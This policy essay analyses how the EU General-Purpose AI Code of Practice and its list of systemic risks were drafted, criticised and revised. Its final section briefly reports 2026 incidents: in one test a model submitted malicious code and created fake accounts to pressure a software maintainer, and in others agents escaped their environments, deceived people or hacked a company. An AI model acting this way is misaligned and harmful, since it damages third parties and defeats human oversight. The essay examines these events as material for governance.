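Once Heron is on sale, the company must reassess its risks every six months, and sooner if circumstances change or it has reason to doubt earlier results. A model on the market for twenty months would get at least three reassessments, in addition to the three checks during training.

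Between reassessments the company monitors how people use Heron. This is fairly easy if Heron runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a criminal can run a copy at home and leave no record. The chairs asked what methods could work in that case. According to CSIS, legislators already knew about this problem when they negotiated the Act. The second draft listed many methods, including incident forms, rewards for reporting faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of the model. These could catch some misuse, mostly after it had happened. One sample KPI was for half of all licensees to report "actionable evidence" on the gravest risks. This target suits openly released models poorly, because their providers may not know how many licensees they have.

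### Burden and firm size

Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said the draft went beyond the AI Act and singled out its publication requirements and testing by "undefined third parties". The trade group TechNet called the draft "simultaneously vague and stringent" and also said it should not go beyond the Act. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, argued that legislators had already rejected compulsory third-party assessment.

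These objections are only partly right about Measures 7 to 11. Most of Measures 8 to 10 spells out evaluation and assessment duties already in Article 55. But the article does not mention forecasts, sharing tools or outside validation, and Sub-Measure 10.3 says that "qualified third parties" shall validate key results. TechNet's phrase is fair, because the November text required companies to use the "best" evaluations without specifying what those were. Even ACT | The App Association, which complained of high compliance costs throughout, expected these Measures to improve safety work "to some degree".

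Critics who agreed on little else opposed lighter duties for small firms. Heiber and Torres objected to unequal treatment because they believed duties should depend on the risk of the application. They already thought the draft burdened American companies disproportionately. ALLAI feared that weaker requirements would let systemic risks spread unchecked, regardless of who built the model.

The November text gave them less to object to than they suggested. It promised small firms "simplified ways of compliance", but Sub-Measure 10.2 tied the depth of testing to risk and uncertainty and did not mention size. The preamble even called detailed assessment particularly important where a provider "lacks relevant expertise", which could mean more work for a newcomer. The sample KPIs in the second draft, which the experts called preliminary, give a better idea of what lighter duties would have meant:

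| What the provider measures | Target | Small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art evaluations | 80% for the highest risk tier, 50% for lower tiers | same |
| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | same |
| Reproduced evaluations, highest tier | 50% | same |
| Evaluations with a stated uncertainty | 100% | same |
| Engineering hours on elicitation, relative to the largest non-safety project | 75% for the highest tier, 33% for lower tiers | same |
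| Evaluations re-run every six months | 100% for the highest tier, 50% for lower tiers | same |
| Fully portable evaluations | 25% | 0% |
| Research hours spent on exploratory safety work | 10% | 0% |
| Parties given guidance on best practice | 10 | 0 |
| New tools shared with at least five others | 3 | 0 |

Small firms would have had to test their own models to the same standard as large ones. Most of the relief for small firms covered work that mainly helps other companies, such as sharing tools, and reducing that work seems unlikely to endanger the public. But exploratory research is how providers find risks that no one has listed. A small firm with a target of zero for this research could meet every other target in the table and still miss those risks, so ALLAI was right to worry about this.

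## Objections to the risk list and what became of it

Several groups thought the six risks in Measure 6 would lead even providers who followed every testing rule to test for the wrong things. They disagreed about which risks were the wrong ones.

### Speculative dangers and documented harms

CDT Europe welcomed the fact that the list was open-ended. But it expected providers to put their effort into the risks that the draft named, so it cared a great deal about which ones those were. Cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction came first, although CDT saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology. It found "loss of control" and loss of trust in the media too poorly defined to evaluate. Discrimination came last, despite studies of biased models in hiring and medicine. CDT called this prioritisation "backwards" and asked for four changes:

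- a broader discrimination entry, covering any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The word "large-scale" might lead providers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal" would leave out grounds such as socio-economic status;
- an entry for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The detection methods known to work mostly recognise existing images, so they do little against newly generated ones;
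- an entry for privacy and mass surveillance, because models memorise personal data and can repeat it, and larger models memorise more;
- an order running from the least to the most speculative risk, or a statement that the order meant nothing.

CDT's argument about scarce resources is a good one for small developers, but it is weaker for the few large companies the experts expected the rules to cover, which have the resources to test for both bias and hacking. A lack of evidence is also a poor reason to skip a test that would provide the evidence.

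The first draft already contained a partial answer in its principle that uncertain risks of severe harm deserve stricter measures. In the text the European Commission published, the experts suggested that a provider facing such a risk should either mitigate it or "robustly demonstrate" that it was extremely unlikely to materialise. The experts and CDT therefore disagreed about the burden of proof. The experts placed it on the provider that considered a grave risk remote, while CDT wanted evidence of a risk before it was given priority.

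CDT also worried about free expression. A provider told to prevent manipulation might suppress ordinary campaigning, and vaccine research can look much like weapons research. CDT asked for narrower definitions and for safeguards based, where possible, on users' behaviour instead of the content of their messages. This concern is in slight tension with its request for more entries on the list, as CDT recognised when it warned that careless filtering of sexual images could also block sex education.

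### Failures of ordinary products

Hugging Face agreed with CDT that the list favoured remote dangers. Its explanation was that several large developers had already published safety frameworks on the same topics and would more readily accept a list built around them. The drawback, in its view, was that a few companies had chosen, framed and measured these risks without outside scrutiny or scientific consensus.

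It found fault with all six types. Weapons risks were remote, and persuasion depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate it in a model alone. Loss of control had no clear definition or threat model (an account of how the harm would occur). Automated AI research was at best a factor in other risks. Cyber offence and discrimination were better founded, but it was unclear how to measure either without knowing where a model would be used.

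What the list missed, according to Hugging Face, was the harm that companies cause by accident when they deploy immature AI very widely. It compared this with the global outage caused by a failure at the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Nobody attacked the affected computers. Too many organisations depended on the same product, and it broke. Hugging Face proposed three categories, organised by how the harm arises:

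- **Inappropriate deployment in critical settings.** AI-written code might cause an outage, or several biased systems might fail the same group of people at once. Researchers could work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should.
- **Information security at scale.** Widespread use of personal data could expose people to military intelligence gathering or to large breaches. Developers would need standards for selecting training data with less personal information in it.
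- **Abuse on a much larger scale.** Hackers could search terabytes of material for leaked passwords and software flaws. Tests could measure a model's useful and harmful performance together, and the same models could warn the people affected.

The first category is the most valuable, because the November list had no compulsory entry for accidents of this kind. The third overlaps heavily with cyber offence. The scheme would also have been hard to turn into commitments, because providers often do not know which hospitals or benefits offices use their models. To address this, Hugging Face proposed that outside researchers lead the work, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel, with developers supplying information and applying the results. That would probably produce better evidence on widespread failures, but Article 55 puts the duty to assess systemic risks on the provider.

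### Additions and a removal

ALLAI wanted a longer list. Its seven additions were:

- job displacement and loss of skills;
- concentration and homogeneity of models;
- environmental impact;
- large-scale unfair competition;
- providers that become "too big to fail";
- loss of human agency and autonomy;
- broad impact on fundamental rights.

The argument for the second is the most developed. If a few models inform more and more decisions, an error in one of them spreads to many products, and fewer independent systems remain to catch it. ALLAI also asked for a forecasting method to keep the list up to date. CAIDP, an AI and digital policy research organisation, asked for an explicit entry on "fundamental rights violations at scale".

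Many of ALLAI's additions are harms that an industry causes to society over years. A provider can test whether Heron, the hypothetical programming assistant, writes working attacks, but not whether it will put programmers out of work, because that depends on employers and competing products. Such harms are no less serious, but they fit poorly in a code addressed to individual companies.

The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wanted to remove automated AI research from the risk list, arguing that faster AI development should not count as detrimental to European science. This slightly misreads the entry, which treated faster development as dangerous because it might produce further models with unpredictable abilities. The committee was more persuasive about "long-horizon planning, forecasting, and strategising", which the draft listed as a dangerous capability. Shops routinely use machine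 learning to forecast demand, and the committee asked the experts to specify when such an ability becomes dangerous. The experts kept the wording almost unchanged in every later version that listed capabilities in full.

### The reply in December

The experts did not answer their critics one by one. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they instead published the considerations they had used to choose the risks, which also answered their own November question about what makes a risk systemic. There were three groups:

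- **The Act's definition.** The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact.
- **The nature of the risk.** Harm may arrive quickly, set off further harm or be irreversible, or a few people may be able to cause a great deal of it.
- **Practicality.** Major international documents recognise the risk, providers can assess it, and someone has already shown how to assess at least part of it.

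These are sensible considerations, but the experts gave them no weights and set no minimum. Discrimination is practical to assess, because researchers have measured bias for years, but it fits the Act's definition poorly, because much weaker models discriminate too. A few people could carry out a biological attack, and the harm could be irreversible, which helps explain why the risk is on the list even though its probability was disputed.

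The practical considerations lend some support to Hugging Face's suspicion. Risks that large developers already tested for had an easier route onto the list, although work by academics also counted. CDT, which had asked for an explicit weighing of probability against severity, got less of an answer. Apart from the Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable", none of the considerations covers how likely a risk is. The experts did add the precautionary principle to the preamble, especially for risks that science cannot yet assess completely. Signatories would consider trends in AI research and adoption when identifying risks. This is the experts' clearest defence against the charge of speculation, because a provider should prepare for the models it is likely to build as well as those it already has.

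The December list had five "selected" risks. Cyber offence now meant enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The weapons entry now included significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors as an example, along with a note protecting legitimate research. "Persuasion and manipulation" became "large-scale, harmful manipulation", which partly addressed CDT's concern about political campaigns. The discrimination entry kept both qualifiers CDT disliked, and the experts excluded intentional misuse and lawful expression from it.

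Automated AI research became an example under the fifth risk, "loss of human oversight", and was also added to the list of capabilities that can be sources of risk. This was a reasonable compromise because it removed the separate entry that the ACM committee had objected to, but still required providers to consider whether a model might dangerously speed up AI development.

Child sexual abuse material, intimate images and privacy went into a second list. Signatories committed to "considering" these risks when looking for additional systemic risks, along with major accidents, dependence on a small number of models, and harm to the environment. In the November draft, the wording was only that they "may identify" further risks. The change was a small gain for CDT, Hugging Face and ALLAI, but a provider could still consider privacy and decide to do nothing more about it.

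In a box added above the list, the AI Office wrote that the list and some of the considerations might belong in its guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code. The experts still kept a list in the Code.

### How discrimination lost its place

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues kept the principle that uncertain risks of severe harm call for stricter measures in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). But they moved discrimination to the optional risks, where privacy remained. They argued that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with these risks better.

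CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found gaps in each of those laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a product built on a powerful model may fall outside the high-risk categories. Regulators were still working out how the General Data Protection Regulation applied to models. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

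The change meant that providers had to define tiers, including an unacceptable one, for the selected risks but not for optional ones. External assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified, so if a provider left out discrimination, they had no duty to point this out.

Lawmakers from several parties who had negotiated the Act also protested to the Commission that they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. In their view, the experts had confused the test for classifying a model with the risks that its provider must assess afterwards. Advanced capabilities might bring a model under the rules, but its provider should then assess all the serious harm it could do.

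The wording of the law is against the lawmakers on this point. Article 3(65) applies the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" to the risk itself, so the condition comes from the law rather than from the experts. The lawmakers have better evidence in Recital 110, which includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples. CDT tried to satisfy the condition directly, citing research showing that larger models could be more prejudiced against African American English even as they understood it better. That is good evidence that scale can make discrimination worse, but smaller models are prejudiced too, so it does not show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

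Hugging Face also objected to the March draft, but it was more concerned about the risks still on the main list than about those removed from it. The remaining risks included two categories it considered among the most problematic.

### The final list

The final Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), lists four "specified systemic risks" that providers must assess, and defines them far better than the November draft did. Loss of control now means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The weapons entry covers accidents as well as attacks, and its test is whether a model significantly lowers barriers or increases the potential impact. Cyber offence has a similar test. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

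Every other risk goes through a separate process. The provider first lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse material, the environment and concentration of power. It then analyses their nature and sources and decides which are systemic. Any risk it identifies gets the same kind of analysis as the four compulsory risks.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
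|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Loss of control | compulsory | compulsory, as loss of human oversight | compulsory |
| Manipulation | compulsory | compulsory | compulsory |
| Automated AI research | compulsory | part of loss of human oversight | source of risk |
| Discrimination | compulsory | compulsory | example to draw on |
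| Privacy | optional | to be considered | example to draw on |
| Sexual abuse material | open question | to be considered | example to draw on |
| Major accidents | optional | to be considered | example to draw on |
| Concentration of power | not named | not named | example to draw on |

Suppose employers use a new model to screen job applications, and it marks down applicants from a minority. The provider must put discrimination on its initial list. It must then ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which the final Code treats as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. If older models show the same bias, the provider can answer no and stop there. CDT and the lawmakers therefore secured a requirement that providers consider discrimination, but no guarantee that they will do anything further. Karathanasis's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the GPAI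 Code of Practice* raises the possibility that providers will exploit ambiguities in the Act's definition, and this step gives them an opportunity to do so.

The chairs of the three working groups on systemic risk defended the narrow reading when the Code came out. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said the legal definition of systemic risk centres on a link to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the computing threshold, so they asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models. Their position is coherent and helps explain why a harm as well documented as discrimination could lose its place on the list to less certain ones.

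The chairs also wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The list appears unchanged as of early December 2026. In late October, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, still interpreted the Code using its July 2025 numbering.

### The disputed risks in 2026

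The critics called several risks speculative two years ago, and newer evidence supports them most strongly on biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This fits CDT's claim that models added little to existing dangers, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

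Models have improved since. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. A developer's decision to take precautions is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that the question was worth raising even without a clear answer.

Automated AI research looks much less speculative than it did. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On largely software tasks, this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would more than triple between the six-monthly reviews that the first draft required. METR's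 tasks cover only part of AI research, but there is now quantitative evidence for the experts' worry that development might outpace assessment.

Loss of control has changed the most. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October 2026, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it reported no harm. Failing to direct a model, as happened here, is far less serious than being unable to shut one down, but both belong under loss of control in the final Code.

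Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, pointed to other incidents over the summer in which agents had escaped their environments and deceived people. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, she later cited a hack by rogue OpenAI agents of Hugging Face, a critic of the November list. Hugging Face had been right that loss of control lacked a clear definition in 2024, but the danger turned out to be less remote than it had thought.

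The AI Office had by then begun to use its powers. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI safety and governance groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to go further and ensure that the EU can check providers' evaluation results for itself, because the most demanding duties still rely on what the companies declare.
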